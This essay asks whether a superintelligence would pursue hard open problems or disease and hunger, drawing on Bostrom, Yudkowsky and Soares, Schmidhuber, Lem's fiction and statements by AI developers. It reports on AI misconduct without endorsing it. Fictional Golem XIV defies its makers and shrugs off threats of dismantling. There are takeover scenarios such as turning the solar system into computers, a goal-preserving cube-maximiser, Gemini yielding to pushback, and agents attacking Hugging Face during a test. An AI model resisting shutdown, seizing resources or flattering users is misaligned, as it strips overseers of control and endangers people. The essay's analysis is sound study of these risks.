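# Would a superintelligent system work on the hardest open problems or on disease and hunger?

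## What the question asks

*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such a system is still hypothetical. If people build one, something will determine how its computing power, labour and time are used. Discussions of this tend to present work on the hardest open problems, such as those in mathematics and physics, as competing with work on basic human needs such as food and health.

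Events in late 2026 made the question less abstract. AI systems settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November, in one case working with a mathematician, while hunger and the major diseases persisted. Nobody has shown that the models behind those proofs meet Bostrom's definition. In its account of the results, the newsletter Understanding AI raised the possibility that such models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

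### Goals and optimisers

Most arguments about what a superintelligence would do treat it as an optimiser, a system that chooses the actions it expects to score highest by some standard. A satnav, for example, compares routes and picks the one with the shortest expected journey time. If the standard were distance instead, the same software, with the same ability to compare routes, could send the driver down a farm track. Treating a superintelligence as an optimiser is an assumption. People optimise inconsistently at best, and a very capable machine might too. But without some such assumption, we can say little about how the machine would divide its effort.

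A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because achieving it helps with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi. This AI would also have reason to pursue the instrumental goal of acquiring more computers, because they would let it calculate more digits.

Proving theorems and meeting human needs can each be a final goal or a means to one. One system might have human health as its final goal and work on a theorem because the mathematics helps it design drugs. Another might have mathematical knowledge as its final goal and keep people well fed because it needs engineers to run its data centres. Someone who watched both systems for a month could easily mistake each one's goal for the other's. The difference would become clear later, for instance when robots could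 do the engineers' work and the second system no longer had a reason to feed anyone.

In standard models of decision-making, the value of a piece of information is how much it improves the expected result of the best decisions an agent can make. Bostrom notes that information that will never affect any decision is therefore worth nothing to an agent that values knowledge only as a means, though he adds that these models are considerably idealised. So a system that didn't value knowledge for its own sake would work on an open problem only if it expected the answer, or something it learned along the way, to change what it did next.

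### Difficulty, importance and cost

A frontier problem is one that the best existing minds cannot yet solve. Problems can be compared on at least three scales: difficulty, importance and resources. Difficulty is the amount and quality of thought needed to find a solution. Importance is how much the solution matters by some standard, here human welfare. Resources are the labour, materials and time needed to carry out the solution once somebody has it. People who ask why a great mind would bother with frontier problems while children go hungry, or with hunger when it could be doing physics, usually have a single scale in mind, from trivial to weighty.

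The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is extremely difficult but matters little to most people. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* described it as having no immediate practical applications. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so even they learned less from the result than they hope to learn from the argument. A proof could still matter a great deal later if its methods turn out to be useful elsewhere, but that importance is indirect and uncertain.

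Delivering a vaccine that already exists is close to the reverse. The task is important and intellectually easy, but it takes a lot of labour. People have to keep the doses cold, drive them down bad roads, find the children and pay the nurses, and then do it again for the children born next year. Extra intelligence would help a little, with better schedules and fewer spoiled doses, but someone would still have to take the vaccine to each village.

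Many human needs are also frontier problems. After some four decades of trying, no one has an effective vaccine against HIV, a problem that is difficult, important and costly. Some diseases persist because nobody knows how to stop them, and others because nobody has paid to get a known remedy to the people who need it. A superintelligence would contribute very differently in each case.

Some obstacles come from other people. *Problems Revisited* (2007), a blog post, distinguishes analytical problems, which people can formulate clearly even when they can't solve them, such as the age of the universe, from social problems, where the parties disagree about both the problem and the solution. A famine in a war zone is often a social problem, because the grain exists but an armed group has closed the road. The obstacle there seems to be less the difficulty of the problem than the time and concessions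 needed to reach agreement. A superintelligence might be a superb negotiator, but it would still have to negotiate or overrule somebody, and whether people would want it to overrule anyone is a separate question.

### Hard for whom?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, disputed an assumption behind all of this, that difficulty is a property of the problem. In an early essay, "Staring into the Singularity", he argued that a problem is hard only for minds below some level of intelligence. A slight increase in intelligence moves some problems from impossible to obvious, he argued, and a substantial increase does the same for all of them. He wrote the essay to drive home how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, according to his mailing-list announcement, *Sites* (1996).

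Taken literally, the claim is false, as readers of the forum LessWrong pointed out when the passage appeared in a thread there, *LWOB Quotes Fall 2009* (2009). Some computations provably need more resources than the universe contains. One commenter also described a logical obstacle, using the halting problem, the task of telling for any computer program whether it will ever stop. Suppose that for every program there were a proof that it stops, a proof that it does not, or a proof that the usual axioms of arithmetic leave the matter open. A machine could then go through all possible proofs in order, and it would eventually find one of the three for each program. A program that stops always has a proof that it does, namely the list of its steps, so a proof that the axioms leave the matter open would also show that the program runs forever. The machine would therefore have solved the halting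 problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can. So some questions cannot even be sorted into the answerable and the unanswerable. Another commenter said that Yudkowsky had already filed the essay among those he labelled wrong, obsolete or just old.

A defender in the same thread suggested reading the passage as a point about how difficulty depends on the mind as well as the problem. People talk as if it were *d*(problem), when it is *d*(mind, problem). The literal claim that for every problem there is some mind for which *d* is small still fails. The weaker claim is that most of the problems that interest people, and that people find very hard, would look obvious to some possible mind. The defender illustrated this with an intelligence that learned the next century of mathematics and theoretical physics in an afternoon. The halting argument doesn't rule that out, and the question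 about superintelligence depends only on the weaker claim.

It is also fairly plausible on ordinary grounds. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Fun Theory* observes that humans get bored with problems that could occupy apes for years. Some of what people call difficulty is confusion. A passage from his later post *On Doing the Impossible*, highlighted in a reader's comment, says that problems in a domain that confuses the solver feel intimidating, and that the solver cannot tell how much work will remain once the confusion clears. If that is right, the usual rankings of open problems by difficulty partly reflect where people are confused.

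Computer scientists have a notion of hardness that does not depend on who is solving the problem. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay on the blog of the investment firm Pebblebed, relies heavily on this notion and is hostile to arguments about AI risk. Complexity theory classifies problems by how many steps even the best method would need as the problem grows. The standard example is finding the shortest route for a salesman who must visit every city on a list and return home. No one knows a method that is fast on every such list, and nearly all experts believe none exists, though this is unproven. On this account, a superintelligence would face the same limits as everyone else.

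That is a fair correction to loose talk about unlimited minds, but it has limited bearing on the present question. Hardness in this sense describes how the work grows across an endless family of cases, so it does not apply to a single conjecture such as Riemann's, which has one answer and does not come in larger sizes. It is also little obstacle to work on disease. A system planning vaccine deliveries to ten thousand villages would face the travelling salesman problem and could probably not guarantee the shortest route. A route within a few per cent of the shortest would be good enough, and existing software already finds such routes.

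The order of difficulty can also differ from one mind to another. The web page *Artificial Intelligence Quotations* quotes Steven Pinker as saying of 35 years of AI research that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". The easy problems he had in mind were things any four-year-old can do, such as recognising a face, lifting a pencil or walking across a room. Software has since become good at recognising faces, but a machine could still solve some problems that people find very hard while failing at others that they find easy.

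The phrase "the hardest open problems" means something different once a superintelligence exists. Problems at the frontier of human research may be routine for the system, which might solve them in passing or not at all. The system would have its own hardest problems, perhaps questions nobody has yet thought to ask, and the undecidability of the halting problem implies that it would never run out of them. A system that preferred whatever it found hardest might have no more interest in a human mathematician's list of problems than in the roads and cold boxes needed to deliver vaccines.

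### What "focus" could mean

"It would focus on the hard problems" can mean that most of the system's effort goes to them, that they come first, or that human needs go unmet. These are very different predictions, but people switch between them.

A superintelligent system could put most of its effort into open problems without neglecting disease and hunger. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it commanded a thousand times the output of today's world economy and put 99 per cent of it into physics. The remaining 1 per cent would be ten times everything that people now produce. If the system spent that on food and medicine, hardly anyone would be hungry, even though an observer could truthfully report that it cared mainly about physics. The share of effort leaves open, however, whether the system would spend the remainder on people at all.

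If hard problems merely come first, the harm depends on how long the sick have to wait. Many more of them would die waiting for a theorem that took forty years than for one that took an afternoon. Putting a hard problem first can also help patients, if solving a problem in chemistry is the fastest way to find a drug.

Only unmet human need is a catastrophe by itself, and some forms of it are worse than others. A system that ignored people would leave them roughly where they are now, which would be a terrible waste of what it could have done. A system that took the land, energy and materials people live on would leave them far worse off. After the November proof, Understanding AI recalled an example from Bostrom's 2014 book in which people ask an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on it. The danger doesn't depend on the problem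 being hard, since a machine that used as many resources to count grains of sand would be just as deadly.

### Three views and where they part

The first view is that hard problems attract a great mind, as they attract many of the best human minds. Such a mind would have little interest in distributing food, because it would see at once how to do it.

Others expect the system's makers to decide what it works on, and to choose human needs because customers, voters and governments will ask for that. Bostrom argues more generally that if designers can build a system that stably pursues the goal they set, the natural prediction is that it will pursue that goal.

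The third view is that the system would pursue goals of its own that serve neither mathematics nor people, because almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). Theorems and people would matter to it only if they helped or hindered those goals.

Much of the disagreement is about the system's goals. People who expect intelligence to bring curiosity will lean towards the open problems, while those who expect it to bring benevolence will lean towards disease and hunger. Bostrom argues that neither is safe to assume. Part of the disagreement is about who directs the system, and whether its builders would still control it once it was much more capable than they were.

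The remaining disagreement is about what stands in the way of ending disease and hunger, and it deserves more attention than it gets. If the obstacle is mostly a lack of knowledge, a superintelligence could do an enormous amount for the sick with a small fraction of its thinking. If it is mostly a lack of labour, money and consent, even a system assigned only to disease and hunger might prove many famous conjectures while it waited for factories to be built and permits to be granted.

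## The view that a great mind would turn to the hardest problems

### A military computer that takes up philosophy

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a mind that outgrows practical work in "Golem XIV", published in part in 1973 and in full in 1981. In the story, which appears in *Imaginary Magnitude*, the United States spends $276 billion on a line of machine strategists. Golem XIV, the last of the series, tells a group of military experts that it has no interest in the supremacy of Pentagon doctrine or in America's position in the world, and it does not give way when they threaten to dismantle it. Another prototype tells a congressional inquiry that geopolitical problems are nothing compared with ontological ones, or questions about what exists. The Pentagon eventually lends Golem to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scientists and philosophers.

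The fictional scientist who introduces the lectures says that Golem has no interest in applied science or power, and that the only trait it shares with people is a purely intellectual curiosity. But Golem would not necessarily care about a list of famous conjectures. It is intrigued by visitors whose talent crosses disciplines, but not by mathematical talent. It has tried and failed to solve the problem of Honest Annie, an even more powerful machine that stopped answering anyone.

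In a lecture about itself, Golem argues that the drive to survive came before intelligence in animals, and that intelligence developed to serve that drive. It considers its own intelligence free from that role. It regards love as one of the ways evolution controls its creatures, so it has none and wants none. It also declines to have a fixed personality, because that would tie its powers to a narrow range of concerns. It does admit to sharing a hunger for infinity with people. It could repeatedly rebuild itself into something more intelligent, and it sees no point at which this would have to stop.

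Golem's argument is inconsistent. Evolution gave people curiosity as well as love, so a mind that discarded every drive with that origin would have to discard both. Golem keeps curiosity and discards love, probably because Lem needed a lecturer. In a comment on the book, Lem explained that he wanted Golem to ponder topics slightly beyond the boundary of human thought. He shared many of its opinions about the accidental origin of the human species, in a milder form. He did not share its view that human emotions and the principles of the Gospels are redundant, and he thought nobody could seriously propose, as Golem does, that people should abandon their humanity to become more intelligent. These disagreements are about what people should value. Lem did not say whether he expected a real machine to lose interest in its work.

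Even Golem gives some of its attention to people. It can lecture while working on its own problems and with several research groups, and it usually uses only between a tenth and a hundredth of its capacity for a session. But a summary on Lem's official site, Lem.pl, mentions Golem's eventual "inexplicable departure from the human world".

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined machines that work on hard problems and also look after people. In his Culture novels, artificial Minds run the ships and habitats where people live in comfort, and in *Excession* (1996) they amuse themselves by inventing universes with different physical laws and working out the mathematics. A Mind can become absorbed in this, which does little harm as long as somebody still looks after the real world. Looking after people takes so little of a Mind's capacity that nearly all of it is left for mathematics. But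 the Minds also like people, a trait Banks could simply give them because he was writing fiction.

### A supply of problems that never runs out

Some scientists have imagined something similar outside fiction. The physicist Freeman Dyson guessed that a mind filling the universe would seek knowledge, as the science writer John Horgan recounts in Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?* Horgan reasons that a single mind that controlled everything would have no use for goals that involve others, such as the power, freedom or love that people expect machines to want. It would still have problems to solve, and Dyson was confident that they would never run out.

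Dyson based this partly on a theorem of Kurt Gödel. Any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical questions undecided, so mathematics cannot be finished. Dyson thought it plausible that physics was open-ended too, since its laws are mathematical. That step is weaker, because the basic laws could be few and fully known even if some questions about their consequences could not be settled by proof.

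In *The Superintelligent Loner* (2015), Kevin Hand, a planetary scientist at NASA, suggests a more modest pursuit. He thinks that thinking machines may commonly end up orbiting a small, long-lived star and simulating the world around them for the satisfaction of getting the simulations right. He argues that they would not need to spread, because the material and energy of one star system should eventually be enough for any calculation. That cannot be quite right if the problems keep getting harder, because some calculations need more material and energy than the universe contains. A mind that insisted on the hardest problems might always want more computers.

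Horgan himself doubts that a cosmic mind would spend its time on puzzles in mathematics or physics. He thinks it would wonder where it came from, which is also a hard problem. All these pictures rely on an endless supply of problems, but that supply is not a reason to want to solve them, just as pi's endless digits are not a reason to compute them. To predict that a machine would seek out unsolved problems, one has to say what in the machine would make it do so.

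### Curiosity as a reward for learning

*Driven by Compression Progress*, by the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), describes an agent that earns reward whenever it gets better at compressing its own experience. To compress data is to find a shorter description from which one can recover the original. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 shrink to one short instruction. Newton's law of gravity compresses records of falling apples, because someone who knows the law can predict most of their contents and needs to store only the rest.

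The agent keeps a complete record of what it has done and observed, and it spends some of its computing time looking for ways to shorten that record. Let *C*(old) be the number of bits it needed for the record before it learned something, and *C*(new) the number it needs for the same record afterwards. The agent's reward for curiosity is then proportional to

*C*(old) − *C*(new),

the number of bits it has saved. A second part of the agent learns to choose the actions that it expects to bring in the most reward of this kind over time. The reward depends on improvement, so a very short description earns nothing once the agent has it. Schmidhuber calls the simplicity of data, as a particular observer sees it, its beauty, and the rate at which that simplicity increases its interestingness.

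He illustrates the two ways data can be boring with a dark room and a screen of white noise. In the dark room, the agent soon predicts everything it will see and has no bits left to save. The noise keeps producing new patterns, but nothing in one pattern helps to predict the next, so the agent cannot save any bits there either. The agent is rewarded for finding a regularity in the data that it had not yet found. It gets bored with what it has mastered and with what seems hopeless given its experience so far. It also drops a problem if the same effort would bring more progress elsewhere.

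This account predicts that the agent would prefer problems just beyond its present ability, which may not be the hardest ones. A superintelligence of this kind could ignore a conjecture that people had failed to prove for a century, either because the proof was obvious to it or because it was making no progress. It might return to a problem it had set aside as hopeless if it later learned something that made progress seem likely.

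Delivering a known cure scores very badly under the formula. A system that takes a vaccine to remote villages might store 10,000 bits about each trip, covering road conditions, the temperature in the cold box and the time spent at each stop. After a few trips it has learned that the river road floods after rain and that the box warms fastest at noon. It can now store the record of one of those trips in 4,000 bits, a saving of 6,000. By the thousandth trip it knows the work about as well as anyone could, and what remains in the record is mostly chance, such as which child ran away from the needle. That trip might save it only a bit or two. The formula gives the trip a low score even though these children need the vaccine as much as the first ones did, because it doesn't count the children.

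Medical research would do much better. The immune system has many regularities that nobody has worked out, so a system driven by this reward might work very hard to find an HIV vaccine and then not distribute the doses.

That outcome assumes that curiosity is the system's only reward, a design Schmidhuber does not recommend. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems that come from outside, and he wants to build in curiosity because it helps with them. Rewards for an outside task may be very rare, and an agent that keeps improving its model of the world should find them sooner. He acknowledges that this assumes curiosity never harms the agent. He says the agent essentially follows its curiosity when there is no outside reward, or when it knows no way to get more of it. If its makers also rewarded it enough for each vaccinated child, it would keep driving to the villages.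 The theory describes a mechanism that could make a system prefer problems at the edge of its abilities, but gives no reason to think a superintelligence would run on that mechanism alone.

### What a curious system would do about people

Schmidhuber has also discussed in interviews how he expects such machines to regard people. The Hindu published one in 2017 under the headline *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he said he expected the interest to fade. Life and the history of civilisation would fascinate the machines at first, because they would want to understand their own origins. Once they understood, they would lose interest, as people do, and would find other AIs the best source of new information. This is what one would expect from the formula, since the agent gets no more reward from people once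 it has learned their regularities.

Schmidhuber seems to find the prospect reassuring. In the interview for the consulting firm BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that superintelligent AIs will be mostly interested in each other, just as frogs are mostly interested in other frogs. People have not killed ants for being less intelligent. He sounded less comfortable in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, where he expected AIs to have many different goals, often partly in conflict with human goals, and said that the survivors would decide in hindsight which values were good.

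The comparison with ants gives little reason to expect help. People have left most ants alone because they have not needed everything that ants live on, but they do not give ants medical care or move a building site to spare a nest. If Schmidhuber is right, a curious superintelligence could leave people unharmed while disease and hunger went on as before.

Elon Musk, by contrast, has argued that a curious AI system would preserve humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. When he presented his AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed making its system "maximally curious" about the universe.

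The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered within days, in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), that scientists are very curious about fruit flies and that this is usually bad for the flies. Scientific curiosity has harmed people too. From 1932 to 1972, doctors of the US Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men in Alabama with untreated syphilis to learn how the disease developed. Penicillin was available as a cure for more than half of that time, but curing the men would have ended the study. A system that was curious about hunger but did not otherwise care about people might want some of them to stay hungry so that it could keep studying them.

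Musk's premise is also weaker than it looks, because he compares people only with having nothing in their place. A system that wanted to learn as much as possible would compare them with the best other use of the same land, energy and matter, which might be a very large telescope. Schmidhuber's theory implies that the system would also run out of things to learn about people, at least as they now live. Lem had a similar idea. His Golem can model visitors so well that it knows what they will say well before they say it.

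The environmental journalist Andrew Revkin makes a broader version of the argument that depends less on humans. He reasons that AI needs energy and information, and that a living planet will always hold more information than a dead one. A superintelligence might therefore see it as in its interest to keep the biosphere thriving and to conserve its species, including humans. Revkin tried the idea on Google's chatbot Gemini, which produced some good objections. Evolution generates new information very slowly by a computer's standards. A machine that had sequenced and mapped the living world might prefer to run simulations of it. It might also gain more from turning the planet into computing hardware than it would lose by destroying the life there.

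Revkin asked in reply whether any machine could be confident that it had captured everything in soils and deep seas, and whether fusion or solar power collected in orbit might remove the conflict over energy. Gemini now agreed with him. It suggested that the biosphere is probably computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can find out what it will do faster than the biosphere itself does it. It also declared that a superintelligence would come to lose nothing by leaving the Earth alone. The point about irreducibility deserves to be taken seriously, but the second claim goes too far, since the Earth's material would have some value even to a machine with plenty of other planets. A chatbot's change of position after a little pushback is also poor evidence of what a superintelligence would conclude.

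If the argument works, it protects the biosphere as a source of information, which is an odd way to protect people. Revkin himself noted that extinction helps generate biological novelty. The same reasoning would give a machine grounds to conserve the malaria parasite, which is alive, complicated and still evolving, because ending the disease would destroy the kind of information the machine is supposed to want.

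### Whether curiosity comes with intelligence

Schmidhuber and Musk both start from a system that somebody has made curious. The stronger view, that a great mind would turn to hard problems because it is a great mind, assumes that curiosity comes with intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that assumption in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a superintelligence would have to investigate what it did not understand, but deny that it would have to care about knowledge for its own sake. Almost any goal gives a system reason to learn about the world. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals.

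A system could instead decide to work on an open problem by calculating the value of information, which is how much an answer can be expected to improve a decision. Suppose a system wants to save lives and can produce only one of two drugs. The first will save 600 people. The second will save 1,000 if a certain conjecture in biology is true and nobody if it is false, and the odds are even. Choosing now, the system picks the first drug, since 600 is better than an average of 500. If it settled the conjecture first, it would save 1,000 people half the time and 600 the other half, an average of 800. Knowing the answer would save 200 more people on average, so the system should look for it if that takes less effort than saving 200 people in some other way.

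If the second drug could save at most 550 people, the system would choose the first whether the conjecture was true or false. Knowing the answer would not help with this decision, even if the conjecture were the deepest in biology. In this calculation, difficulty only counts against a problem, because a harder problem takes more effort to solve.

One reply is that nobody can calculate the value of discoveries that nobody foresees. Number theorists studied prime numbers for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to encrypt messages. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a machine could learn from such cases which kinds of questions have tended to prove useful for unexpected reasons, and set aside time for those without enjoying the work. They give the example of digging up a discoloured patch of ground in case there is treasure, which is worth doing when digging takes little effort.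 Such a system would do some research with no visible use, and quite possibly a lot.

They also think no one could talk such an AI into enjoying the work. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. If offered curiosity, it might correctly predict that it would be glad of it afterwards. But it would decline, because it would also predict that satisfying its curiosity would use up resources and leave it with fewer cubes. They compare the offer to a drug that makes people delight in opening car doors. Opening the door is a useful step towards driving to the shops, but someone who loved doing it for its own sake might never leave the car park.

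Yudkowsky and Soares treat boredom in the same way, arguing that a machine doesn't need it to avoid getting stuck in a rut, as a person might. In the standard textbook version of the problem, a row of levers pays out different rewards, and there is too little time to try them all. The best policy is to try some of them, learn how much the rewards vary, and then keep pulling one lever until time runs out. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might use up one galaxy in its first million years trying every plausible recipe and every technology that could conceivably help. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time, without caring that a human would find this dull.

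They do not expect a real superintelligence to want only cheesecake, but the example shows that a system could do an immense amount of research without valuing any of it, and then stop. For the first million years, an observer would have trouble telling this machine from Dyson's seeker of knowledge. The two might choose different problems, though, because the cheesecake machine would skip any question whose answer could not improve the cheesecake.

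The argument about boredom also removes a common reason for thinking that a great mind would find human needs beneath it, which is that meeting them is repetitive work. A machine that doesn't get bored could deliver the same vaccine indefinitely. If its final goal were human health, it would have as much reason to vaccinate the thousandth village as the first.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely investigate things purely because it calculated that doing so would serve its goals, rather than out of curiosity as people do, but they say this is not guaranteed. Large language models might come to value for their own sake some of the strategies that helped them in training, as humans did. An AI whose makers rewarded it early on for exploring might develop its own desires about finding things out. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that these would closely resemble human curiosity,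 and they think an AI that started out with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with the more efficient calculation.

That last suggestion seems to conflict with the titanium cube example. The cube-maker refuses to change its goal because the change would mean fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse to become one that made discoveries only when they were useful, because it would then make fewer. It would give up its curiosity only if it had other goals that mattered more to it. So if training did produce a final goal of solving hard problems, greater intelligence would probably not remove it. Developers already train models heavily on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers. Researchers have begun to examine whether this gives a model a lasting preference for such problems, or only skill at them,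 by measuring which tasks present models prefer.

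## The view that its makers would put it to work on disease and hunger

People who expect a superintelligence to work on disease and hunger see it as something like a very able employee that does the work its employer chooses, and they expect its makers to choose curing disease and feeding people. They seldom ask what the system would find interesting. If its makers can tell it what to do, it hardly matters whether curiosity comes with intelligence.

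### What the developers have promised

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known version of this argument in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). He imagined millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and predicted that they could make fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology in five to ten. He expected this to make nearly all natural infectious diseases reliably preventable or treatable and to eliminate most cancer. He was less sure about poverty, because he thought inventing a technology would be easier than getting it past corruption and weak institutions, but he hoped that poor countries' economies might grow by 20 per cent a year.

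Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might help cure all disease, perhaps within a decade or so. He has a better record than most people who make such predictions, having shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, wants to build the choice of work into the system. In "Towards Humanist Superintelligence" (2025), he described systems that stay within set limits and work on particular problems, such as diagnosing illness or producing cheap clean energy. A system that could do only medicine would not work on number theory instead, but it would be too narrow to count as a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

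All three men run organisations that need investors and public goodwill, so their promises are weak evidence of what they would do with such a system. Amodei has also become more cautious, calling in 2026 for developers to slow their gains in capability so that safety work could catch up. If his earlier essay was right about medicine, slowing down would delay cures.

### Bostrom's model of the cost of waiting

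In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long it is worth delaying superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and he expects that a superintelligence could devise cures for all diseases and restore the old to youthful health.

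The simplest version of his model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 per cent a year, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching then raises average life expectancy if

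(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

That doesn't make a 97 per cent chance of extinction acceptable. In the calculation, a small chance of an enormously long life makes up for the near-certain loss of an ordinary one, and most people would refuse that bet. Bostrom's later versions account for this by giving extra years less weight when they come at the end of an already long life. They also allow the launch to be delayed while safety research lowers the risk, though people would die in the meantime. In many of the cases he tries, the best delay is a few years or less. He tends to favour building the system quickly and then pausing for some months or years before putting it to full use, because researchers would learn a lot about its safety once they could study the system itself.

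The general form of his condition shows how much depends on what the system works on. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch and *m*₁ the risk after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ stand for the quality of life before and after. Launching now is then worthwhile for people alive today if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

With the figures above and no change in quality of life, the limit is again 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. If the system worked on physics and changed neither death rates nor quality of life, the fraction would equal one and the limit would be zero, so no risk would be worth taking. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that does what people intend would work on medicine. His paper is about when to launch it, and he doesn't argue that anyone would choose to use it for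 medicine.

Bostrom also concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. Those who are worse off have less to lose, and the old and the sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later and safer launch. People in poor countries are younger on average, but he finds that this does not make up for their shorter lives. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to favor an earlier launch.

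If Bostrom is right, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence built quickly for their own sake. But the treatments would have to reach them, and Bostrom sets aside most questions about who would benefit, though he notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others. As a rough estimate using his formula, someone with a one in a hundred chance of receiving the therapy, and 40 years to live without it, could expect about 54 more years on average after a successful launch. The highest risk worth taking would drop from 97 per cent to about 25 per cent.

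The paper also counts only people already alive. Extinction would also prevent every future generation, but Bostrom leaves an analysis that includes them for later work. The Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström responded angrily to this paper and to another that Amodei had recently posted. He read both as arguments for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

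### Whether to wait for the cure

A donor who expects a superintelligence to end disease and hunger soon might conclude that buying mosquito nets today is pointless. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a similar argument for working now only on making sure that a superintelligence does what people intend, and leaving the other challenges of rapid AI progress, which are the paper's subject, until later. The argument is that a superintelligence that does what people intend could solve those challenges, while one that catastrophically fails to do so would make preparing for them useless.

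This is wrong as advice about malaria, because a child who dies this year cannot be helped by a system that arrives in five years. Bostrom's figures make saving that child now even more valuable, because a survivor who would normally have perhaps 60 or 70 years ahead might now live to receive treatments that bring 1,400. He also doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments have to go through long trials and then spread around the world. Nobody knows when, or whether, a superintelligence will arrive.

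The argument is stronger against charity whose benefits come late than against feeding people who need food now. Someone endowing a research institute that expects its first results in 2060 should probably ask whether a machine will produce them sooner.

### How developers divide their computing power

Developers already have to choose between uses for their machines, so there is some evidence about how they choose. Sam Altman of OpenAI described one such choice in "Abundant Intelligence" (2025), a short post in favour of building far more computing infrastructure. With 10 gigawatts of computing power, he wrote, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to give every student on Earth a personal tutor. If computing power stayed scarce, someone would have to decide which came first. He thought nobody would want to, so he proposed building enough for both.

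OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for the output of AI models is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Altman's example also leaves out what most of the chips are used for today. Developers use inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, largely to answer customers. They use most of their remaining compute for research and development, which covers training new models and running the experiments that help design them.

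Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, wrote in Townhall that by one estimate frontier developers spend less than 40 per cent of their computing power on inference. He did not say whose estimate it was. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, and its revenue and profit margin imply another $2.7 billion on inference, which is just under 40 per cent of the combined total. These figures rest on press reports, partly of the company's own projections. On Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between the two uses in 2025, after giving the larger share to research and development in 2024. Thayer's number is therefore believable for Anthropic in 2025, but it does not describe the whole industry.

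Thayer's further claim that everything else goes towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, is too simple. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to research and experiments, with less going to the final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other developers. People direct much of this research, and some of it improves the products that customers use. Inference compute can also go towards building the next model, as when a developer's engineers use its own model to write training software. A high share for inference would therefore not prove that a company's computing was being used for anyone outside it.

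### The dispute of autumn 2026

The division of computing power became a political issue after July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. More than 1,300 employees of AI developers signed a letter asking the industry to slow down, and Amodei followed with his own essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with calls for a slowdown. Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* reported his view that one of the best ways to develop AI safely is to commit the "significant majority" of computing power to serving people rather than race towards recursive self-improvement. In November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that Zuckerberg had asked this of every lab, including Meta's own. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quoted Wang describing those to be served as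 "people and customers".

In August, Zuckerberg explained in *The Future is for Everyone* that by serving people he meant letting each person direct superintelligence for themselves, for example to discover a drug to cure a relative's disease. Meta would offer free versions of its tools to "billions of people", according to CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*. Under this plan, Meta itself would not put the system to work on disease and hunger. Some users would ask it about cancer, but many more would probably ask for help with everyday tasks such as email.

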